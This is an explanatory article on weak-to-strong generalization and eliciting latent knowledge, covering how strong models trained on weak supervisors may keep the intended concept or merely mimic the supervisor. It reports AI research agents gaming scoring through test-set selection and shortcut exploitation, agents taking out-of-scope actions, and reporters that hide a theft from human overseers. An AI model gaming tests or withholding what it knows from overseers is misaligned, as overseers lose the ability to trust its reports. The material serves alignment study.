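# Whether a much stronger AI model keeps a weaker model's meaning in unfamiliar situations

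## How a strong model learns from a weak model's decisions

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable AI model (the strong student) learns a task from the decisions of a less capable model (the weak teacher) and then does the task better than the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for a set of experiments at OpenAI. The teacher can also be a human who judges a model's work.

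Better accuracy does not show whether the student has learned the distinction its developers had in mind or another rule that gives the same answers on the cases people have checked. The difference matters because developers expect to depend on supervisors weaker than the models they train. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the weak model stands in for humans, who may soon face millions of lines of code too complicated for them to check. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes that an AI already usually judges the model's actions in one of the two main methods of alignment training.

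### The training procedure

The procedure starts with two pretrained models, which have learned from large amounts of text or images but have not specialised in the task. The task might be deciding whether a piece of code is safe. Developers first fine-tune the smaller model, which means training it further on a narrow dataset, in this case code samples whose true labels they know. The fine-tuned model becomes the teacher, which does better than chance but still makes mistakes.

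The teacher then labels a new set of code samples. Its labels can be "hard", meaning either "safe" or "unsafe", or "soft", meaning a probability such as 80% safe. Burns and colleagues turned 22 language datasets into yes-or-no questions and used soft labels for them. For chess puzzles, they used only the weak model's top move as the label.

Next, developers fine-tune the larger model on the teacher's labels, and the true labels play no part. For a yes-or-no question with soft labels, training adjusts the student so as to lower the average of

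loss = −[t log s + (1 − t) log(1 − s)]

where t is the teacher's probability of "yes" on a case and s is the student's. For any given t the loss is lowest when s equals t. So a student that reproduces the teacher exactly, mistakes included, gets the best possible score, and the truth appears nowhere in the formula. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about students that learn to match a weak teacher's text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one): the optimum of the training is the weak model itself, or a target derived from it.

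Finally, the student handles cases where no teacher checks its answers. In an experiment, the researchers can measure how well it does because they have true labels for a test set. They also fine-tune a second copy of the strong model on true labels to learn how well the student could have done with perfect teaching. Burns and colleagues point out that these true labels would not exist in the situation their experiment imitates, where models solve tasks that humans cannot evaluate.

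All of this can be done with small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, both from the openly available Qwen family. Each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. The teacher judged which of two chat replies was better and whether mathematical solutions and programs were correct.

### The intended concept and the teacher's rule

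The intended concept is the distinction that developers want the teacher's decisions to track, such as whether code is safe. The teacher's rule is whatever those decisions actually track, errors included. For example, a teacher might call code unsafe whenever it contains a function from a list of known dangerous ones. This rule gives the right answer for nearly all ordinary code, but containing a listed function is not the same as being unsafe.

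How much the gap between the two matters depends on the kind of error. If a teacher errs at random in 5% of cases, its mistakes have no pattern for a student to carry over to new cases, but if it misjudges every dangerous program without a listed function, the student can learn that pattern. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), a statistical study of this kind of training, makes the same distinction. A teacher can help a student by filtering noise out of the data the teacher learned from, but a student that matches a systematically wrong teacher adopts its errors. Weak models mostly make systematic errors. Burns and colleagues note that their teachers' errors depended on the content of the case, which makes them much harder to deal with than errors scattered evenly over the labels.

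Suppose the student then sees a dangerous program that calls none of the listed functions. If it has learned the intended concept, it flags the program. This is an example of kept meaning, where the student decides by the intended concept in unfamiliar situations, even when the teacher would have been wrong. If the student approves the program because the teacher would have approved it, that is mimicry. (A student that answers by predicting what a human teacher would say is known as a human simulator.) The student may also have learned a third rule, such as that code with tidy comments is safe, because in training the teacher happened to approve exactly the code with tidy comments. Such a rule fits the training labels but can fail where the teacher would have been right. Drift is any departure from the intended concept in unfamiliar situations, whether by mimicry or by a third rule.

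A real student could mix these types, keeping the meaning on one sort of program and copying its teacher on another, so the outcome depends on both the student and the range of situations.

In their 2023 experiments, Burns and colleagues considered two possibilities. The student might imitate its teacher's errors, since it is trained to reproduce the teacher's labels. Or a strong pretrained model might already represent the task well enough that weak labels merely bring out what it knows. Ordinary test cases cannot decide between these possibilities, because the intended concept and the teacher's rule give the same answer on most of them. Tests that aim to tell kept meaning from mimicry therefore rely on disagreement cases, which are inputs where the concept and the rule give different answers.

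### Where the unfamiliarity comes in

"Unfamiliar" can mean unfamiliar to the teacher or to the student, and the literature often uses "distribution shift" for both. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three datasets, so readers can tell which is meant. The teacher learns from the source data and then labels the fine-tuning data. The student learns from the fine-tuning data and is then tested on the target data. In the original OpenAI experiments, all three datasets came from the same distribution.

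Teacher-side shift occurs when the fine-tuning data differ from the source data, so the teacher has to label cases unlike those it was trained on. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who knows one type of scan and misreads scans from a different machine. The labels get worse before the student sees them. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) models this problem theoretically. It uses the example of cows, which mostly appear in pastures, and camels, which mostly appear in deserts. The share of animals on unusual backgrounds can differ between the data the teacher learned from and the data it labels. In this model, a student with enough labels always beats its teacher if the shares are equal, but may fail to if they differ, even with unlimited labels.

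When the target data differ from the fine-tuning data, the student has to act in cases unlike any the teacher labelled. The question of whether the student keeps the teacher's meaning is mostly about this student-side shift. A result about one kind of shift is weak evidence about the other. Jeon and colleagues, for example, moved from clean photographs to blurred and otherwise corrupted ones, but they drew both the fine-tuning data and the target data from the corrupted set. Their student was therefore tested on the kind of picture it had trained on, using labels from a teacher that had not trained on such pictures. Wen and colleagues included a test of student-side shift, using data unlike the data their students had trained on.

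Their test cases are unfamiliar because they are harder than the training cases or come from a different domain or origin. Students trained on easy to medium programming problems were tested on medium-hard to very hard ones, and students that learned chat preferences from one pair of datasets had to judge replies from another pair.

The student's own actions can also lead it into unfamiliar situations. When a model writes text or carries out a long task, each step becomes part of the input for the next. If the student learned from text that the teacher wrote, it continued only from the teacher's steps in training, but in use it continues from its own. An early step that the teacher would not have taken can therefore lead to a position that no training example resembles. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) discusses this mismatch between training and use for reasoning models, though with a teacher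 larger than the student.

One remedy is *on-policy* training, in which the student acts and the teacher judges what the student did. This removes much of the student-side shift, but the teacher must now label a stronger model's behaviour in situations the teacher never trained on. Asking the teacher to label harder problems has the same drawback. Such remedies often move the unfamiliarity from the student to the teacher, and removing it requires input at some point from someone who knows the right answer.

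Pachocki calls generalization to new situations the fundamental challenge of AI alignment. He gives the example of an incident involving OpenAI's own agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a trained boundary against manipulating people, but took other actions that were out of scope and went against the spirit of what they had learned in other settings. We can't tell from his account which rule the agents had learned, or whether a weaker model had taught it to them.

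### An example in numbers

Suppose each case has an intended feature u, which always gives the right answer, and a cue v, which usually does. The teacher bases its answers on v. The feature and the cue agree in 95% of the training cases and 50% of the new situations.

These proportions match those of Waterbirds, a standard image benchmark in which a model classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, while in the test images each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Here u is the bird and v is the background, and the teacher in this example has learned to use the background.

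A student that follows v matches all of the teacher's labels. A student that follows u matches 95% of them and looks slightly worse, even though it is right and the label is wrong in the other 5% of cases. With hard labels, the student that follows u also can't get its average loss below about 0.20, which it reaches by giving each answer 95% confidence, whereas the student that follows v can get its loss arbitrarily close to zero. Anything that favours u has to come from outside the labels, such as what the student learned in pretraining or stopping the training early.

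In the new situations, the student that follows v is right half the time, and the student that follows u is always right. A third student could follow another cue, w, which agreed with v throughout training but gives the right answer in only 30% of the new situations.

The usual way to score such students is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues defined as

PGR = (student trained on weak labels − teacher) / (student trained on true labels − teacher)

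where each term is an accuracy on the same test cases. A score of 1 means that weak labels served the student as well as true labels would have, and 0 means that it did no better than its teacher. On the new cases the teacher is right 50% of the time. Assume that a student trained on true labels learns u and is always right. The student that follows u then scores (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1, the one that follows v scores (0.5 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0, and the one that follows w scores (0.3 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.4.

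| Student follows | Matches the teacher's training labels | Right on training cases | Right on new cases | PGR on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u (kept meaning) | 95% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| v (mimicry) | 100% | 95% | 50% | 0 |
| w (third rule) | 100% | 95% | 30% | −0.4 |

With only the teacher's labels, a developer can see just the first column of figures, where the student worth having ranks last. The students that follow v and w also behave identically on every training case, so even true labels for those cases would not help the developer tell them apart.

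Jeon and colleagues found negative scores on 11 of the 19 kinds of image corruption they tried. A student with a negative score can't be copying its teacher exactly, since a perfect copy would score 0. In the example, the student that follows w is wrong in 70% of the new cases and its teacher in 50%, so in at least 20% of the new cases the student is wrong and the teacher is right.

A score of 0 is harder to interpret, because a student that followed some cue unrelated to both u and v would also be right half the time and score 0, although it would agree with its teacher on only half the cases. Scores in between can hide a drop in accuracy. A student whose accuracy falls from 95% on familiar cases to 75% on new ones still scores 0.5, because its teacher's accuracy fell further. Another trained model's accuracy sets the top of the scale, and that model can also make mistakes. If the student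 trained on true labels were right in only 90% of the new cases, the student that follows u would score 1.25.

Calculating PGR also requires true labels for the new cases, and no number of unlabelled cases can replace them. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove a result of this kind for students that learn linearly. They construct two worlds with the same inputs, teachers and trained students that differ only in the right answers. The first teacher's student has a squared error 1 higher than its teacher's in one world and 3 lower in the other. So without true labels, no method can reliably tell whether training on the teacher's labels helped or hurt. Li and Cai also show that little information is missing and that a limited number of true labels can supply it. But their proof takes those labels from the same distribution as the student's other data, and there may be nobody able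 to provide labels for the situations in which a strong model would work unchecked.

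## First view: the strong model already has the concept

If a student keeps the meaning, something other than the labels must have led it to the intended concept. Burns and colleagues proposed in December 2023 that pretraining does this. A model that can write complicated programs should also be able to tell whether a program does what the user asked. The teacher's labels then only have to indicate which of the student's existing concepts the task calls for, rather than teach it a new skill. Researchers call this *elicitation*.

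### Why wrong labels could still pick out the right concept

Suppose a student model learned 1,000 yes-or-no distinctions in pretraining that it can readily apply to code, and "safe" is one of them. The teacher labels 1,000 programs and gets 750 right, and its errors don't correlate with any of the other distinctions. The student's concept of safety then matches 750 of the labels. A distinction unrelated to safety matches about 500, and it would be very rare for even one of them to match more than 570 by chance. So labels that are wrong a quarter of the time are still enough to identify the right concept, and a student that adopts it makes none of the teacher's mistakes.

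The calculation fails if the teacher's own rule is among the 1,000, because that rule matches every label. The view therefore also depends on the teacher's errors being harder for a strong model to reproduce than the concept behind them. There is some reason to expect this, because a weak model's errors come largely from its limits, and a stronger model may never have needed to represent those limits to predict text. Fine-tuning is also short compared with pretraining, so it favours distinctions the student can already draw over ones it would have to learn.

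With unlimited data, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, plain training on the weak labels should still lead the student to imitate them perfectly, including their errors. The view therefore covers only what the student learns first, from a limited number of labels.

### The 2023 experiments

The OpenAI team used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They tried many pairings of teacher and student on three kinds of task. The first kind used 22 language datasets covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. For each dataset, they trained the teacher on one half of the data and had it label the other half for the student. In chess, the teacher learned from 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000, and the student had to find the best first move in 5,000 new ones. The third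 task was reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people will prefer. Developers use such predictions to train the chatbot, so this task is the closest of the three to real alignment work.

Students beat their teachers in nearly every pairing, but the margins varied widely. On the language tasks, PGR rose with the student's size and was often above 50% for the largest students. When a model at the level of GPT-2, released in 2019, taught GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half of the gap.

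In chess, PGR could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it fell as the student grew and was close to zero for the smallest teachers. Some large students solved fewer puzzles after training on a much weaker teacher's moves than the same model did without fine-tuning, so the training can't only have elicited what they already knew. On reward modelling, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

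Some of the team's other measurements support the first claim, that the strong model already has the concept. On seven language tasks, they put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. Small models did badly, but for the largest models, prompting was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks. Five examples can hardly teach a skill, so these models must have had most of it already.

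The researchers also studied the student's internal activations using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict an answer from those activations. Probes trained with true labels on untouched pretrained models were right 72% of the time on average, against 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on weak labels before training the probes, again with true labels, the probes' accuracy rose to 78%. So training on a weak teacher's flawed answers had made the right answers easier to read from the student's activations, and the probes were noticeably more accurate than the student's own outputs. Using this in practice would still take some true labels, or another way to find the right direction in the activations.

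The poor result on reward modelling may mean that pretrained models don't represent "the reply people prefer" very clearly. Any failure could be explained this way, so the explanation needs testing. Burns and colleagues tested it by first training the student to predict the text of the same ChatGPT conversations, including both good and bad replies, without the human ratings. PGR then rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. Making the subject more familiar to the student helped, as the view predicts, but most of the gap remained.

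The second claim, about the teacher's errors, got mixed support. Students agreed with their teachers noticeably more often than the teachers were right, so they were copying some of the mistakes. Yet larger students copied fewer of them than smaller ones did, on all three kinds of task, although a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever its teacher does. (*Disagreement of this kind can be a good sign:* *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree.)

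The order in which students learned also fits the view. Where the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the labels once. The students seem to have picked up something close to the concept early and the teacher's errors later. When the researchers used true labels to choose the best moment to stop, median PGR on the language tasks was 15 points higher than at the end of training, and the gain on reward modelling was about 5 points. A developer without true labels would have to guess when to stop.

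### A loss that backs the student's own answer

If the student already has the concept, training should let it overrule a label that is wrong. Burns and colleagues tried to achieve this by adding a second term to the loss, which they call an auxiliary confidence loss. Write CE(t, s) for the ordinary loss given earlier, with the teacher's probability t as the target for the student's s. The new loss is

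L = (1 − α) CE(t, s) + α CE(ŝ, s)

where ŝ is the student's own answer, rounded to 1 if s is above a threshold and to 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much that answer counts. Because the loss is linear in its target, the same formula can be written as

L = CE((1 − α) t + α ŝ, s)

which shows that the student now trains on a blend of its teacher's answer and its own.

Suppose the teacher gives a program a 10% probability of being safe and the student gives it 70%. Plain training pulls the student towards 10%. If the threshold is 50%, the student's answer rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the value the researchers used for their largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.775, so training makes the student slightly more confident that the program is safe. Even if the teacher's probability were 0%, the target would only fall to 0.75. For smaller students α was 0.5, so a teacher probability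 of 0% could lower the target to 0.5.

The weight starts at zero and rises to its full value over the first fifth of training. At first, only the teacher's labels count, so the student can learn from them what the question is before its own answers have any influence. The threshold also moves, so that exactly half of each batch rounds to "yes". This works because the datasets had about as many positive cases as negative ones. If only 1% of programs were dangerous, rounding half of them to "yes" would be badly wrong, and developers would have to estimate the right share from the teacher's predictions.

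With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the new loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student did almost as well as it would have with true labels. It also copied fewer of its teacher's mistakes, and in a handful of settings its answers matched the true labels more often than the labels it had trained on. This last result is the best evidence in the 2023 work for the elicitation view, because a student that only imitated its teacher would match the teacher's labels more often than the true ones.

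The method did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students. It also helped little, or did harm, when teacher and student were close in ability and on datasets where larger models did worse even with true labels. It may fail because its formula reinforces whatever answer the student leans towards, whether that answer is correct or a confident mistake. If the student has already settled on its teacher's rule, or on some third rule, the formula will reinforce that rule instead.

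### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

A developer can also cross a large gap between teacher and student in steps. In bootstrapping, a small model teaches a slightly larger one, which then labels fresh data for an even larger one, and so on up to the strongest model. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess with two intermediate models and a new set of 50,000 puzzles for each step. Accuracy kept rising as the gap widened, whereas it had levelled off under plain training, and the largest students gained most.

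Bootstrapping worked where the size of the gap had been the problem. In preliminary tests, it brought only small improvements on the language tasks, where PGR did not fall with larger gaps, and none on reward modelling. Each student also becomes the next teacher, so a mistake that survives one step becomes part of the labels for the next. In the 2024 version of their paper, Burns and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether bootstrapping leads to "model collapse", in which models degrade as they train on other models' output.

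### Two ways the experiments may flatter the view

The paper lists two differences between its experiments and the problem it addresses, and both make the results look better than they otherwise might. One is that the students had little practice at imitating small language models, whereas a future model that has learned from human text will be very good at predicting what humans say. In terms of the example above, a human teacher's rule is much more likely to be among the 1,000 distinctions the student can readily apply.

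An extreme test of this added a sentence to every prompt that revealed the teacher's verdict, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then imitate its teacher just by reading the prompt. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046 ± 0.108, though a few tasks still showed a real gain. The strong model's knowledge of the tasks had not changed, so making imitation easier was enough to remove nearly all of the benefit.

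A more controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers took a GPT-4-family model's internal features for a set of science questions and trained simple linear classifiers on them. The teacher could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could copy the teacher perfectly. When trained on the teacher's labels, the student did little better than the teacher. When the researchers replaced the teacher's errors with the same number of random ones, the student's accuracy rose well above that of its labels. The result therefore depended on whether the student could predict the errors.

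The other difference is that the pretraining data may already include people's answers to similar questions, which are common on the internet. Knowledge that goes beyond what any human has written might be harder to elicit. To test this, the team used students that had learned from images without labels. The teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. A stronger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 42%. Elicitation therefore doesn't require a model to have seen the answers in pretraining, at least for concepts as visible as the kind of object in a photograph.

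### Anthropic's automated researchers

The highest scores so far come from a study that Anthropic published in April 2026. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both this study and the OpenAI paper. The study used the small Qwen pair described earlier and tested chat preference, a task that resembles the reward modelling on which the 2023 methods had done worst. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

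Several of the methods they found are forms of elicitation. One, which scored 0.78, treats the teacher's label as an unreliable report and combines it with the untrained student's own leaning by Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives reply A a 75% chance of being better, and the teacher prefers B but is right only 60% of the time on such cases. The chance that A is better is then

(0.75 × 0.4) / (0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 0.67

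and the student trains on that figure instead of on the teacher's verdict. Like the confidence loss, this lets the student's prior knowledge outweigh a doubtful label, but it also estimates how doubtful each label is.

Another method, which scored 0.93, first searches the student's activations, without labels, for a direction that gives consistent answers when the two replies swap places. The teacher's labels then determine which end of the direction means "better". Next, the method uses those labels for a first round of training, weighted by how much they agree with the direction. This is close to a pure case of the elicitation argument, because the concept comes from the student and the teacher's labels identify it.

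The agents' two best methods were also tested on mathematics and code, with only their settings changed. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the best human-tuned result on code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's answers before any fine-tuning, which were much weaker on code. This is what one would expect under the elicitation view, since such methods work only to the extent that the student's own answers are good.

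A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, gained only half a point, within the noise. The trial apparently didn't test the method that had scored 0.97. Anthropic describes the method it used as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one based on Bayes' rule, which had scored 0.78. The base model's preferences between replies were too weak to use for correcting the labels. The researchers suspect they asked for those preferences too crudely, by having the model name A or B in a single token, and they did not try letting it reason first. One failed trial can't show whether a production model lacks the concept or the researchers failed to elicit it.

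The 0.97 should be discounted somewhat. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set helped them choose their methods. In the extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best and built on it. Agents also found ways around the problem, for instance by noticing that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught doing this. The results on mathematics and code are less subject to this selection, since the agents had developed the methods on chat data. The essay *takes on automating alignment* argues that people might have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. That argument concerns how good Claude is at research, and matters much less to how far a weak teacher's labels can go.

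### What the view still needs for unfamiliar situations

The main OpenAI experiments didn't test the student on data unlike its training data. Anthropic's chat test set mixed familiar and unfamiliar data, so a combined score doesn't show how the student did on the unfamiliar part. Even a good score on unfamiliar data isn't conclusive, because Wen and colleagues found that methods that exploited accidental patterns in mathematics and code data still scored well on unfamiliar test sets.

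To cover student-side shift, this view must also assume that the student learned the intended concept and not a similar one that matches it on the training cases. Neither the labels nor the confidence loss can show which concept the student learned, since it can be equally sure of either. The student's version of the concept must also stay accurate in the new situations. A model's concept of safe code might be accurate for the programs people write today but poor for programs that no person could have written.

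Burns and colleagues state this kind of assumption in an appendix. Their plan for aligning more capable models depends on such a model having a concept like honesty that is natural enough to elicit and is "extrapolated in the way we would endorse if we could understand everything" the model understands. They also assume that pretrained models do not start out with long-term goals that would lead them to deceive their trainers, and that the concept either survives heavy optimisation or does not need to. They do not claim that these assumptions hold by default, and their experiments leave the assumption about extrapolation largely untested.

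Their closest test used no weak teacher. They fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers, then tested them on harder ones. The models often improved on puzzles somewhat beyond their training range, up to a difficulty rating of 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 and above, they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Preliminary results on language tasks were more encouraging, but GPT-4 had judged which questions were easy and may have let some hard ones into the training set. In chess, at least, correct labels on easy puzzles weren't enough to bring out better play on the hardest ones, and a weak teacher's labels would also contain errors.

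An author who worked at OpenAI at the time objects to the whole approach in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*. The post calls the research "unpromising from the get-go" because it stayed within the concepts of mainstream machine learning. The author thinks that field lacked, for example, the concept of situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as the fact that it is in training. The post also argues that "correct generalization" is not a well-defined idea. If so, that is also a problem for PGR, which assumes that every test case has a right answer.

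The first reply is apparently from Leo Gao, one of the paper's authors, who partly concedes the point. As he remembers it, the project deliberately framed alignment in machine learning terms so that more researchers could contribute, and this "didn't pan out". Neither he nor the critic disputes the measured gains.

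## Second view: the strong model learns to predict its teacher

A strong model can have the intended concept and still not use it to answer, as happened when the OpenAI team put the teacher's verdict in the prompt. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, had already argued that training a strong model on a weaker judge's answers may produce a model that predicts the judge, even if the strong model knows the right answer.

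The weak teacher in the original argument is a human, but the argument also applies when the teacher is a weaker model, because a stronger model could learn to predict that model's verdicts too.

### The guarded diamond

In their example, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond from thieves. It has a camera and many machines for stopping intruders. The machines can be combined in too many ways for the owner to operate them, so an AI does. The AI's core is a model called the predictor, which takes the camera's recording so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and another model learns to predict their judgments. A search program then goes through many action sequences and carries out the one with the best predicted outcome.

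People can follow some of these sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated. One complicated sequence might end with the diamond on its pedestal, and another with a thief leaving with the diamond while a screen in front of the camera shows a picture of it. Both produce the same video. But to predict the second video correctly, the predictor must have worked out that the screen would be there. In that sense it knows that the diamond is gone, though its output doesn't show this. Christiano and colleagues call the task of getting a model to report such facts *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK).

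The owner could install more cameras, but this helps only until the vault's AI finds plans that defeat all of them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* aims for a solution that doesn't depend on an arms race between people and their own AI.

Their starting proposal is to add a *reporter*, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train it only on cases that people can judge with confidence, such as those where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is crude and obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly about plans that nobody can follow. This is student-side shift, because the later plans for operating the vault are more sophisticated than any that people labelled.

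### Two reporters that pass the same training

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the value of the first. For example, an arrow might run from "a robber covers the camera" to "the video shows a diamond". Inference means using the known values of some variables to calculate probabilities for the others.

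The two nets can contain very different variables. The human's net might have one for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

A *direct translator* is a reporter that converts the predictor's conclusions into the human's variables and answers from those. When asked where the diamond is, it finds the points in space that contain diamond and checks whether they lie inside the vault, in the pack or far away. It reports the theft even if the video looks good. If the predictor is mistaken, the translator will be too, so it keeps the intended meaning only to the extent that the predictor is right about the world.

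A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, then uses the human's net to work out what a person with that information would conclude. It mimics the person's conclusion even though another part of the system's computation contains the truth.

The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let z be the predictor's internal state and let Q pick out the answer to a question from a description in human terms. Then

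translator's answer = Q(T(z))

simulator's answer = Q(H(o(z)))

where T translates the predictor's state into human terms, o extracts the actions and the video, and H is the inference that a human would draw from them. The simulator discards everything in z that people can't see.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
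| The vault stops the robber | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber openly takes the diamond | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber takes it behind a screen | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like those in the first two rows. People leave out disagreement cases, like the one in the third row, because they can't label them reliably.

The paper acknowledges that real neural networks surely don't reason with one tidy Bayes net. But it argues that a training method good enough for a real, messy model should also work in this simple case, and it predicts that the messiness will, if anything, make an honest reporter harder to train.

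### What a wrong label does

The translator and the simulator have exactly the same loss when the labels contain no errors. Whether training produces the translator or the simulator then depends on its *inductive bias*, meaning its tendency to arrive at some rules sooner than others that fit the data equally well.

The simulator and the translator fit correct labels equally well, but the simulator has a lower loss when labels are wrong. A person produced the labels by watching videos and drawing conclusions, and the simulator reproduces that process. If the labeller overlooks a badly hidden screen and marks the diamond as safe, the simulator predicts that label, while the translator incurs a loss for correctly answering that the diamond is gone.

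If one of 10,000 yes-or-no labels is wrong in a way that the simulator predicts, the translator's lowest possible total loss is about 15 bits (using the loss given earlier, with logarithms to base 2). It reaches that total by giving every answer 99.99% confidence. The simulator's total loss can be arbitrarily close to zero. If training picks the rule with the lowest sum of loss and description length, both in bits, it still picks the translator when the translator's description is more than about 15 bits shorter than the simulator's. With 100 predictable errors, the translator's description would have to be about 810 bits shorter.

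So a single error decides the matter only if the two reporters are otherwise nearly equal.

Christiano and colleagues set labelling errors aside for a similar reason. A training method that favoured the translator on perfect data would still favour it if the data contained some errors, and developers could reduce the number of errors. They could penalise only answers that people are confident are wrong, or train an AI critic to point out how a labeller might have been misled. They could also recheck the few labels that have an unusually strong influence on the reporter. Christiano and colleagues think the inductive bias is more likely to be a fundamental obstacle, because training might favour a simulator even if every label were correct.

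### Better-informed labellers

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests remedies through a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" looks for any possible situation in which it would fail. To win, the breaker must describe a reporter that passes the training but later gives a plainly wrong answer to a question it understands, although the model has the information needed to answer correctly.

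According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a contest for new training methods drew 197 proposals. Thirty-two won between $5,000 and $20,000 for getting past every counterexample published by then, and the organisers responded with new counterexamples.

One remedy is to take labels from someone who knows more than a viewer of the video. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to deceive a second person who is watching, and then records what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, numbered 1 to 100. The operator thinks of 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong, while the translator gets it right.

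But the reporter could instead simulate a more thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses. It would then pass the new training too, but would still fail on an attack that no human could think of, such as one that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that people don't know about.

Developers might therefore use AI assistants to teach the labellers whatever they are missing. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that these assistants are honest. They object that training a model to predict how a protein folds may take much less computation than training one that can also explain to people why it folds that way. If so, the predictor will learn things that no assistant trained with a similar amount of computation can teach. The reporter can then simulate a human who has learned everything such assistants can teach.

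Some contestants proposed training the reporter on a series of increasingly careful judges, H(1), H(2), ..., H(N), hoping it would extrapolate from them to the truth. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter might only learn to simulate some judge H(M), slightly more careful than H(N), and that a good enough plan could still deceive that judge.

The 2021 report also considers having people adopt whichever Bayes net predicts the videos best. That net might have no variable for "diamond", in which case the concept may have no definite counterpart in the stronger model.

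Better labellers reduce the number of disagreement cases, which is valuable in practice. But they give no reason to expect training to favour the translator, because there is always a simulator of the better labeller too.

### Why translation can cost more than simulation

If labels can't separate the two reporters, the training method might. Developers can add a penalty to the loss:

total = loss on the labels + λ × penalty

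where λ sets the penalty's weight. With error-free labels, the loss is equal for both reporters, so the one with the lower penalty wins. The difficulty is to find a penalty that is always lower for the translator.

Complexity is an obvious candidate. The simulator has to contain the human's entire model of the world and a way of reasoning with it. The translator only needs to map each human concept to the predictor's variables, which sounds much simpler.

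For a small predictor, the translation may well be simpler than the human's net. But the translation may have to grow as the predictor becomes more capable, while the human's net stays the same size. If the predictor describes a room as a set of solid objects, counting the people in it is fairly easy. If it describes the room as molecules, then as atoms, then as fields, each level adds to the work of identifying which patterns are people.

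Suppose that simulating the human takes a million lines of code for any predictor, and that translating takes one line for every 1,000 variables in the predictor's net. Translation takes less code for nets with fewer than a billion variables and more for larger ones. These numbers are invented, but if the translation code keeps growing with the net while the simulation code stays the same length, translation will eventually take more code.

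Christiano and colleagues give a more precise example using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change according to fixed rules about their neighbours. The predictor tracks every cell. The humans in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid, and they think in terms of objects, such as a thing of size 5 that moves diagonally. To find an object in the predictor's state, the translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up the object, so the translator's description grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. Christiano and colleagues assume that the rules people use for how objects behave grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, simulating the human could be simpler and faster than translating.

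They concede that the physical example isn't very realistic. It also can't continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. For the view to hold, translation must become the more demanding option before the predictor stops growing. Neither example shows at what size that would happen, or whether it would happen in a real model.

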